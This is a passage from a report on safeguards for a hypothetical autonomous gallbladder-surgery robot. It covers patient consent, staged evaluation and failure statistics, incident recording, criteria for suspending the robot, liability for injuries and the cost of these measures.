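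Understanding is the weakest point. The Australian researchers found no difference in knowledge, trust or regret between people who used the website and people who did not, but their sample was too small to be conclusive. In the German emergency departments, 95% of patients said they had understood the content well. Yet when staff asked them immediately afterwards what they had agreed to, 10% to 16% gave an answer that did not match the form, depending on the item. Most mismatches came from patients who had agreed but did not remember doing so.

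**Staff time** is modest for each patient but adds up over a year. The median time in the emergency departments was ten minutes, and staff at the rheumatology clinic spent up to 15. In the Italian study, a film cut the staff's explanation from about 20 minutes to five, and staff thought participants understood more. A hospital that performs 200 robotic gallbladder removals a year would need about 50 hours of staff time at 15 minutes each, or 17 hours at five minutes. Even so, *Nationally standardized broad consent in practice* reports that German university hospitals have been unable to set aside enough staff, rooms and time for their modular form, and a tight budget kept the Dutch hospital from improving its process.

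### Too many choices, and too much blame

Some clinicians argue that more disclosure hurts patients. *Anaesthetists' and surgeons' attitudes towards informed consent in the UK* found several anaesthetists who considered the consent process inappropriate because it might confuse patients or deter them from surgery. It cites a study in which up to 40% of patients felt more anxious after hearing the risks. Anxiety about a real risk is a poor reason to hide it, but the concern about giving patients too much information is fair. Many people would rather not choose among several options. Among 322 people in Ghana and Nigeria who had heard of informed consent, 58% preferred one broad consent and only 6% preferred tiered consent, according to *Biological sample donation and informed consent for neurobiobanking*. By contrast, *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*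 cites a study in which 60% of 279 participants wanted some limit on what they agreed to.

Mascalzoni and colleagues answer the objection about "consent fatigue" by saying that their participants choose how researchers contact them and that the regular contact did not overwhelm them. Surgeons can apply the same principle by offering few choices and letting patients delegate them. In *The consent process*, a British interview study, most patients were content for doctors to decide. One had signed for "whatever else" and woke to find she had had more surgery than she expected, though she was glad of it. Patients can legitimately say "I'd like you to choose" as long as they know what options the surgeon will choose between.

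The more serious objection is that if a patient ticks "robot" and the robot cuts the common bile duct, the hospital might say that the patient chose the risk. Patients cannot inspect a control program or judge a speed limit, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible for either. Consent makes the operation lawful and covers risks the surgeon explained, but it does not excuse poor testing of the robot or a supervisor who was looking away.

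Two rules would avoid shifting responsibility for the robot onto patients. First, patients should choose only on matters of value, such as who acts on their body, what to do about a finding that can wait, and who may keep the video. The hospital should decide the technical questions and offer only options it would defend even if no patient had chosen them. Second, the consent form should not include any statement that the patient "accepts responsibility" for the robot.

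### A form and a conversation

*Ethical, Legal, and Practical Concerns Surrounding the Implemention of New Forms*, a German interview study, concluded that legal requirements mainly dictate which choices appear on consent forms. A surgical form should start instead from what patients are likely to object to. This one would fit on a page:

| Question | Choices | If the patient leaves it blank |
|---|---|---|
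| Who clips and cuts? | The robot, with the surgeon supervising; the surgeon by hand | The surgeon by hand |
| What if the surgeon finds something that can wait? | Photograph it; also take a small sample | Photograph it |
| May the surgeon open the abdomen if necessary? | Yes; I want to discuss this | No operation until they have discussed it |
| May the manufacturer use the recording to train robots? | Yes; no | No |
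| May researchers use it for other purposes? | Universities and hospitals; companies too; nobody | Nobody |

The hospital fills in the surgeon's name, the software version and the last date for withdrawing the recording. The third column is necessary because some people leave questions blank. At the rheumatology clinic, six patients signed the form without answering any of its eight questions, and the clinic rightly treated each blank as a refusal.

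The conversation takes place in stages:

1. **At a clinic visit**, the surgeon explains the operation, checks that the patient has understood, and goes through the choices. The questions about recordings come last, after the patient has decided about the operation.
2. **About a week before surgery**, a nurse telephones to ask whether the patient has changed any answer, and tells the patient about any change of surgeon or software.
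3. **On the day**, the surgeon only confirms the choices. A patient who now refuses the robot has the operation by hand.
4. **Before the robot starts**, the surgeon reads the choices aloud to the team and enters them into the robot, which should then be unable to perform a step the patient refused.
5. **Afterwards**, the surgeon tells the patient what the robot did and repeats the date for withdrawing the recording.

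A signature reveals little about whether any of this happened. *Surgical informed consent practice and associated factors among adult postoperative patients* surveyed 310 surgical patients in Mekelle, Ethiopia. In 99% of cases the patient or a relative had signed a form, but only 15% had heard whether there was an alternative treatment. A hospital can look for signs that its own consent has become a formality:

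- More than a few patients sign on the day of surgery.
- Nobody has refused the robot in the last 100 operations, or every patient of one surgeon ticks the same boxes.
- Staff telephone ten patients a week after surgery, and more than one cannot say who made the cuts.
- The software version on the form differs from the one in the robot's log.
- A patient asks for the operation by hand, and nobody can offer a date.

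## Approving first use, watching for failures and assigning responsibility

A hospital cannot learn everything about the hypothetical gallbladder robot before the robot operates on people. The hospital has to decide how much evidence it needs to begin, which events would make it stop using the robot, and who should be held responsible if a patient is injured.

### From the bench to routine use

In 2009 surgeons and researchers published the IDEAL framework (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study), which sets out stages for testing new operations and devices. *IDEAL-D Framework for Device Innovation* (Marcus, Bennett and colleagues, 2021) recommends what to do in a stage 0, before the first patient. *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery* (Ota, Smith and colleagues, 2020) summarises the later stages. The last column applies the framework to the gallbladder robot.

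| Stage | Patients and surgeons | What the gallbladder robot should show |
|---|---|---|
| 0, before patients | None | It works on organs outside the body, then in live animals that breathe and bleed, and it stops safely at the worst moments |
| 1, Idea | Fewer than ten patients, very few surgeons | It can clip and cut in a person without serious harm |
| 2a, Development | A few selected patients and surgeons | It works repeatedly while engineers refine it and document every change |
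| 2b, Exploration | Many patients and surgeons | Surgeons who did not help to develop it can supervise it, in more varied anatomy |
| 3, Assessment | Many patients, well-defined uses | A fixed version does at least as well as surgeons operating by hand, preferably in a randomised trial |
| 4, Long-term study | Everyone eligible | A registry finds no excess of rare or late injuries |

On this scale, SRT-H and MedBot's robot are both still at stage 0.

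Marcus and colleagues want more proof for devices that are more invasive or carry more risk. To assess the risks, investigators list every foreseeable failure, score its likelihood and severity, and multiply the two scores. The result can mislead because, on five-point scales, a clip that often drops harmlessly (5 × 1) scores the same as a rare cut through the common bile duct (1 × 5). Nobody knows how likely a learned policy is to make that cut, so the manufacturer should have a tested countermeasure for it whatever the score.

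*From scanner to scalpel* (Saini, Jassar and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to AI. A program may have learned from thousands of past cases and still have no record in live use, so the amount of training data is a poor guide to its stage in the framework. The paper recommends silent testing first, where feasible. The gallbladder robot's program would run while a surgeon operated using the same camera. It would record which tube it would have clipped, but would not move any instruments. A hospital could collect hundreds of cases this way at almost no risk to patients. But silent testing cannot show how the robot copes with the results of its own movements, because the surgeon's movements determine what the camera shows next.

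*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a SAGES white paper (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), describes similar advice for robots that contain AI. Developers should examine the AI separately before testing the whole robot in simulators and then in patients. This helps engineers work out later whether a robot misread the anatomy or moved badly.

Surgeons have followed the IDEAL stages with new teleoperated robots. *IDEAL–compliant implementation of the Dexter® surgical robot in cholecystectomy* covers stages 2a and 2b for gallbladder removal. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found that only Intuitive's robots had been through every stage. In *Health technology assessment of surgical robots*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) note that adoption kept rising after a randomised trial called ROLARR found no significant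 advantage over keyhole surgery.

Researchers also mislabel the stages. *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation* describes a team that called its first three patients stage 2a and the next 15 stage 2b. Both labels were one stage too advanced. A committee should therefore ask for the number and type of cases that a label covers.

### What eight successes prove

If a robot fails with probability *p* in each operation, the chance of *n* operations without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

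> upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | The number of live pigs in the STAR experiment |
| 8 | 31% | SRT-H's gallbladders |
| 40 | 7.2% | The invented record in the consent explanation |
| 100 | 3.0% | Six months at a hospital that does 200 operations a year |
| 299 | 1.0% | Eighteen months at the same hospital |
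| 998 | 0.3% | Nearly five years at the same hospital |

The last row matters because surgeons injure the bile duct in roughly 0.3% of ordinary keyhole operations. A robot exactly as safe as a surgeon would injure about three patients in 998 operations and have only a 5% chance of injuring none. Requiring 998 operations without an injury would therefore reject most robots that are as safe as surgeons.

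A randomised trial would have to be very large to detect a change in rare injuries. It would need about 7,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of bile duct injuries from 0.3% to 0.6%. Guzman and colleagues want evidence that AI tools for gallbladder surgery reduce these injuries, but detecting a fall from 0.3% to 0.15% would take about 15,600 patients in each group. A realistic trial would have to compare more frequent events, such as bleeding and misplaced clips, while a registry tracks the rarest injuries.

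The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose the robot completes 40 operations without an injury, but the surgeon has to stop it three times to prevent one. Together, the surgeon and robot have an injury rate of zero, but the robot's own failure rate could be as high as 18%. A hospital needs both figures, because the robot's own rate indicates what would happen when the surgeon is slow or distracted.

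The formula assumes that every operation has the same chance of failure, independent of the others, and that future operations resemble past ones. After 299 successes on healthy-looking gallbladders, the failure rate in inflamed ones is still unknown. Retraining the control program can change how it behaves in any patient, so the count restarts at zero for the new version. If the manufacturer retrains the program every six months, a hospital doing 200 operations a year will never complete more than 100 with one version. Hospitals should therefore pool their results by software version.

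The manufacturer can regain some confidence by running the new version on recordings of old operations. This would show whether it now picks the wrong tube, but not whether it moves safely.

Two further problems make a clean record look better than it is. Forty operations supervised by one excellent surgeon are weaker evidence of how the robot would perform under other surgeons than forty operations supervised by different surgeons. Some bile duct injuries also take months to cause symptoms, so recent operations should not yet count as successes.

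### What a committee should demand

The surgeon who wants to use the robot should not also approve it. According to Counsel, the lead surgeon in the Stephen Pettitt case, described earlier, had watched only four relevant robotic operations and had arranged the main aspects of the procedure with little or no oversight.

George, in *Robotic Surgical Administrative Readiness*, recommends a hospital robotics committee with clinical, technical, financial, legal and executive members. It would decide how much autonomy to allow in each procedure and who approves software updates that change the robot's behaviour. Saini and colleagues would add ethicists and patient representatives. The committee also needs at least one member who can read the test data without the manufacturer's help.

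The demands below are proposals for the gallbladder robot. They come on top of regulatory approval, or permission for a clinical trial.

| Proposed step | Evidence to demand first |
|---|---|
| Run the program silently | Results from organs and live animals, and consent to use the recordings |
| Let the robot place clips while the surgeon cuts | 299 silent cases without choosing a wrong tube; live-animal tests of stops with a clip half closed; a team that has passed the simulator test and undocking drills |
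| Let the robot cut too | 100 operations, pooled between hospitals, without a clip on the wrong tube; an explanation for every time the surgeon stopped the robot |
| Include inflamed gallbladders | A new silent test on such patients, then a return to clips only |
| Remove an approval, or let one surgeon watch two robots | A new simulator test of that arrangement, then a trial against the existing one |

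Starting with clips alone adds handovers between robot and surgeon but leaves the irreversible step to the surgeon. The first ten operations should be on different days so the team can review each recording before the next operation.

The figure of 299 rules out only wrong-choice rates above 1%, which is higher than the 0.3% injury rate, but the surgeon also has to approve each first clip. If the simulator test shows that surgeons miss fewer than 5% of wrong choices, multiplying the two limits gives an estimate of fewer than one wrong clip in 2,000 operations (0.01 × 0.05). This estimate holds only if the robot and surgeon make mistakes independently. Scarred anatomy can mislead both, so the true rate could be much closer to 1%. The committee should therefore test surgeons on the cases that are hardest for the robot.

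### Recalls of devices without clinical testing

Recall records suggest that problems with AI medical devices often appear soon after regulators clear them. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had cleared. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. A recall can mean a software correction as well as removal from the market. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for type of manufacturer, year and medical specialty.

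*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 903 devices, but the cause was less certain. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap narrowed when the researchers allowed for differences between devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely.

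Lack of clinical testing is therefore a warning sign, but these studies do not prove that it causes recalls. Most of the devices were for radiology, so the figures do not predict the recall rate for surgical robots. However, Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of products combining software with a physical device were recalled, compared with 2.1% of software sold alone. Surgical robots belong to the first group. The most commonly reported problem with recalled devices was that people had not used them as the manufacturer expected, which laboratory tests of the software alone would miss.

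A committee should also read any clinical study it receives. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that 13 of 43 recalled devices had a clinical study, but details of the study's design were available for only four of the 13. The hospital should check for recalls every week, because Lee, Kramer and colleagues found that 59% of recalls were still unresolved when their study ended.

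### The record after an incident

George imagines a hospital where an algorithm misidentifies tissue during surgery and no one recorded who approved its use. The hospital then cannot tell whether the surgeon or the software made the error. Counsel suggests a surgical version of an aircraft's flight recorder, since robots can already store video and the exact movements of the surgeon's hands and the instruments. An autonomous robot needs a fuller record because the surgeon may not have been moving the instruments.

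| Part of the record | What it should contain | What reviewers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Every camera, and exactly what the surgeon's screen displayed | Whether anyone could have seen the error |
| Commands | The program's instructions, the surgeon's inputs, and the actual movements and forces | Whether the robot followed its commands |
| Alarms | Every alarm, including false ones, and the response | Whether a warning came in time |
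| Software | The version, settings and operating limits | Whether anything had changed |
| Control | Who or what controlled each instrument, every handover and how long it took, and who could override the robot | Who could have prevented the injury |

Much of the last row comes from Marano and colleagues, whose list of things to observe includes control transfers, override rights, handover times and the state of the automation.

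All parts of the system need to record time from the same clock. Suppose an instrument starts to drift at 0 seconds, touches an artery at 0.9 seconds, and the surgeon presses stop at 1.3 seconds. The surgeon reacted faster than most people could, but too late to prevent the contact. If the video clock runs one second behind the pedal's clock, the surgeon appears to have taken 2.3 seconds to respond, which could be mistaken for inattention.

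The hospital should lock a copy of the record before anyone restarts the robot, and should be able to read it without the manufacturer's software. The supervising surgeon and bedside assistant should write down what they remember before they watch the video.

A review panel could consist of two surgeons from other hospitals, a nurse, an engineer who does not work for the manufacturer, and a patient representative. The manufacturer should answer questions but have no vote. People who know that a patient was injured tend to find the warning signs obvious. To counter this, the panel should mix the recording of the operation with several normal ones, show them to surgeons who do not know the outcome, and count how many press stop in time.

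Staff may resent constant recording. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* warns that such recording could discourage teams from accepting high-risk patients. The hospital should promise to use the recordings for safety reviews, not to rank surgeons.

The panel should also examine near misses, because a robot that wrongly chooses the common bile duct has made the same mistake whether or not the surgeon rejects the choice and prevents an injury. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues argue that doctors underreport near misses because reporting takes a lot of work and could expose them to liability. They propose a standard reporting system that includes near misses.

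### When to suspend the robot

Guzman and colleagues call for automatic shutdown triggers for high-risk systems, but leave the number of trial operations and the deadline for reporting a critical incident as "X". A hospital has to choose its own numbers. For the gallbladder robot, any one of these events should suspend use at once:

- The robot clips or cuts the wrong structure, even if the surgeon repairs the damage.
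- It moves under its own program after someone has pressed stop.
- It performs a step that the patient refused.
- Part of the record is missing.
- The manufacturer or a regulator issues a safety warning about that software version.

Less serious events need a threshold for suspending the robot. If surgeons normally have to stop the robot in 2% of operations, four or more necessary stops in 50 operations would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. A threshold of four stops would also detect a rise to 10% in about three of four blocks of 50 operations. A lower threshold would detect more problems but suspend a safe robot more often.

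One named person should have the power to suspend the robot at any hour without consulting the committee. The suspension should cover every robot in the hospital that runs the same software, and the hospital should tell other hospitals that use that software. Saini and colleagues also recommend rules for returning to an earlier software version. Going back is sensible only if the newer version introduced the fault, the earlier one is still approved, and the staff remember how it behaves.

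Only the committee should lift a suspension, after the manufacturer has found the cause and tested the correction on the recorded incident. Saini and colleagues would return each major update to an earlier stage of evaluation, which for the gallbladder robot would usually mean silent testing. Sometimes nobody will find the cause of a failure. One unexplained wrong clip in 200 operations is compatible with a true rate above 2%, so the robot should not resume clipping just because the other 199 operations had no wrong clip.

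### Who is liable for an injury

In a negligence claim, the patient has to prove that someone took less care than the law requires and that this caused the injury. A hospital usually also answers for the negligence of its employees. In a product liability claim, the patient generally has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. (Many American courts do ask whether a safer design was reasonably possible.)

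| What happened | Who is probably liable | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon approves a clip on the wrong duct without looking | Surgeon, hospital and perhaps manufacturer | A careful surgeon would have checked, but the robot also chose the wrong duct |
| The robot hits an artery 0.9 seconds after the first visible error | Manufacturer | Nobody could have stopped it in time |
| The robot stalls, and a surgeon who has never practised a takeover injures the patient | Hospital and perhaps manufacturer | One or both failed to train the surgeon |
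| The team uses the robot on an inflamed gallbladder outside its operating limits | Surgeon and hospital | They ignored a clear restriction |

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out that without a recognised licence for operating surgical robots, a court has no clear standard for how much training is enough. Counsel reviewed the law in England and Wales and found no reported case on civil liability for robotic surgery, but expected ordinary negligence law and the Consumer Protection Act 1987 to give patients adequate redress.

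The European Union's new product liability directive, 2024/2853, has been in force since December 2024 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The new rules cover products that reach the market after that date, and the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. Hospitals should check whether their own country has put the directive into law, because patients generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company.

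Several of the changes would help a patient injured by the gallbladder robot. The manufacturer can be liable for a defect it introduces later through a software update. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the robot was defective if it refuses. A court can also presume that the robot was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the patient shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. If a defect and a surgeon's mistake both contributed to the injury, the mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the manufacturer may recover some of the money from the surgeon or hospital.

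Manufacturers can still escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law excludes this defence. The maker of a learned policy might argue that nobody could have predicted its behaviour in a patient with rare anatomy. A court should be reluctant to accept this if the manufacturer never tested the robot on unusual anatomy.

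### The supervisor who could not have stopped it

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A surgeon supervising the gallbladder robot could easily end up in this position, because the surgeon is identifiable, licensed and insured, and pressed the confirmation pedal. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues observe that liability tends to shift to the surgeon when nobody reports a breakdown. A robot that smoothly clips the wrong duct has not broken down in the usual sense, so its error may look like the surgeon's.

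In principle, negligence law already protects a surgeon who could not have done better. But the surgeon may face a disciplinary inquiry, a settlement and a damaged reputation long before a court examines the reaction times, and the manufacturer may hold the data that would clear the surgeon. The objection is right that the surgeon is likely to be blamed, even if the law is not meant to work that way.

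Supervisors should bear some responsibility, because some errors are easy to prevent and patients rely on surgeons to prevent them. Saini and colleagues want hospitals to assign responsibilities across a system's whole life, rather than rely only on the clinician's ability to override it. A fair rule is to hold people responsible for what they had the time, information and authority to prevent. Missing a visible error does not prove negligence, since even experts looking for an injury sometimes miss it.

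Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose a Robot Impact Assessment with six steps. The hospital and manufacturer would describe the setting, describe the robot, identify the relevant law, identify the risks, address them, and agree on who monitors the results. The assessment's most useful question is who is accountable for each measure that reduces a risk. If only the surgeon is accountable for stopping the robot from operating on the wrong duct, the committee can ask for test results showing that surgeons catch this error. But the assessment also includes the question "Is the robot safe to use?", which a manufacturer could answer with just "yes". The assessment would protect supervisors only if each answer had to cite evidence.

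Their proposed Robo-terms, the standard terms for allocating roles, would save each hospital from negotiating its own contract. They could also make matters worse. A powerful manufacturer could insist on terms that make the surgeon responsible for everything the robot does, and small hospitals would have to accept. The terms should therefore follow the same rule of control. One might read:

> The manufacturer pays the patient's compensation and the surgeon's legal costs if the robot injures the patient through a movement that nobody approved, and if the injury followed the first visible error in less time than 95% of surgeons needed to stop the robot in testing.

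This term would give the manufacturer a financial reason to slow the robot down or add a pause. It would not limit the patient's right to sue, because a contract between a hospital and a manufacturer does not bind the patient.

Compulsory insurance would help patients more directly. Counsel notes that Britain has passed a law creating such a scheme for driverless cars, with strict liability, and suggests that a similar one might suit robots in healthcare. An insurer could pay the patient first and dispute liability with the surgeon, hospital and manufacturer afterwards, so the patient would not have to wait for experts to agree on what the video shows.

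### What the safeguards cost

Zhang and colleagues report that a surgical robot can cost $2 million or more and that disposable instruments can add thousands of dollars to each operation. Nobody has published a price for the safeguards. The estimate below is for a hospital that performs 200 robotic gallbladder removals a year.

| Safeguard | Assumption | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A 15-minute conversation and a five-minute call for each patient | 67 |
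| Checking recordings | 15 minutes for each operation | 50 |
| Simulator test | 12 surgeons and 12 assistants, five hours each, once a year | 120 |
| Emergency drills | Three teams of six, two hours, three times a year | 108 |
| Committee | Eight members, six two-hour meetings | 96 |
| **Total** | | **441** |

The drills also occupy an operating room for 18 hours, and the approval pauses add about three more. At an assumed $150 per staff hour and $40 per minute of operating-room time, the total is about $117,000 a year, or just under $600 per operation. Simulator equipment, data storage and insurance would increase the total, as would a second simulator test if the manufacturer retrained the program during the year.

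For a busy hospital, the safeguards add modestly to the cost of the robot. At 50 operations a year, however, they would cost nearly $2,000 per operation, because the test, drills and committee cost the same regardless of the number of patients. The robot also saves little labour, since a surgeon and assistant must stay with it throughout. Its financial case therefore depends on better results for patients, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

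The hospitals that could benefit most from autonomous robots may be least able to afford to use them safely. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* cites an estimate that the world needs about 143 million more operations a year than it performs, and warns that research and industry are concentrated in rich countries. A robot does not solve a shortage of surgeons if it needs an expert supervisor and a team ready to finish the operation without it. A region short of surgeons would usually do better to spend the money on training staff and equipping ordinary operating rooms.

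Smaller hospitals can share much of the fixed cost. Several could use one simulator, one review panel and one registry, and a public body could publish test results for each software version so that hospitals do not have to repeat the tests. Each team would still have to practise undocking the robot in its own operating room. A hospital that cannot pay for those drills, or for a surgeon who can finish the operation by hand, should not use the robot on patients.
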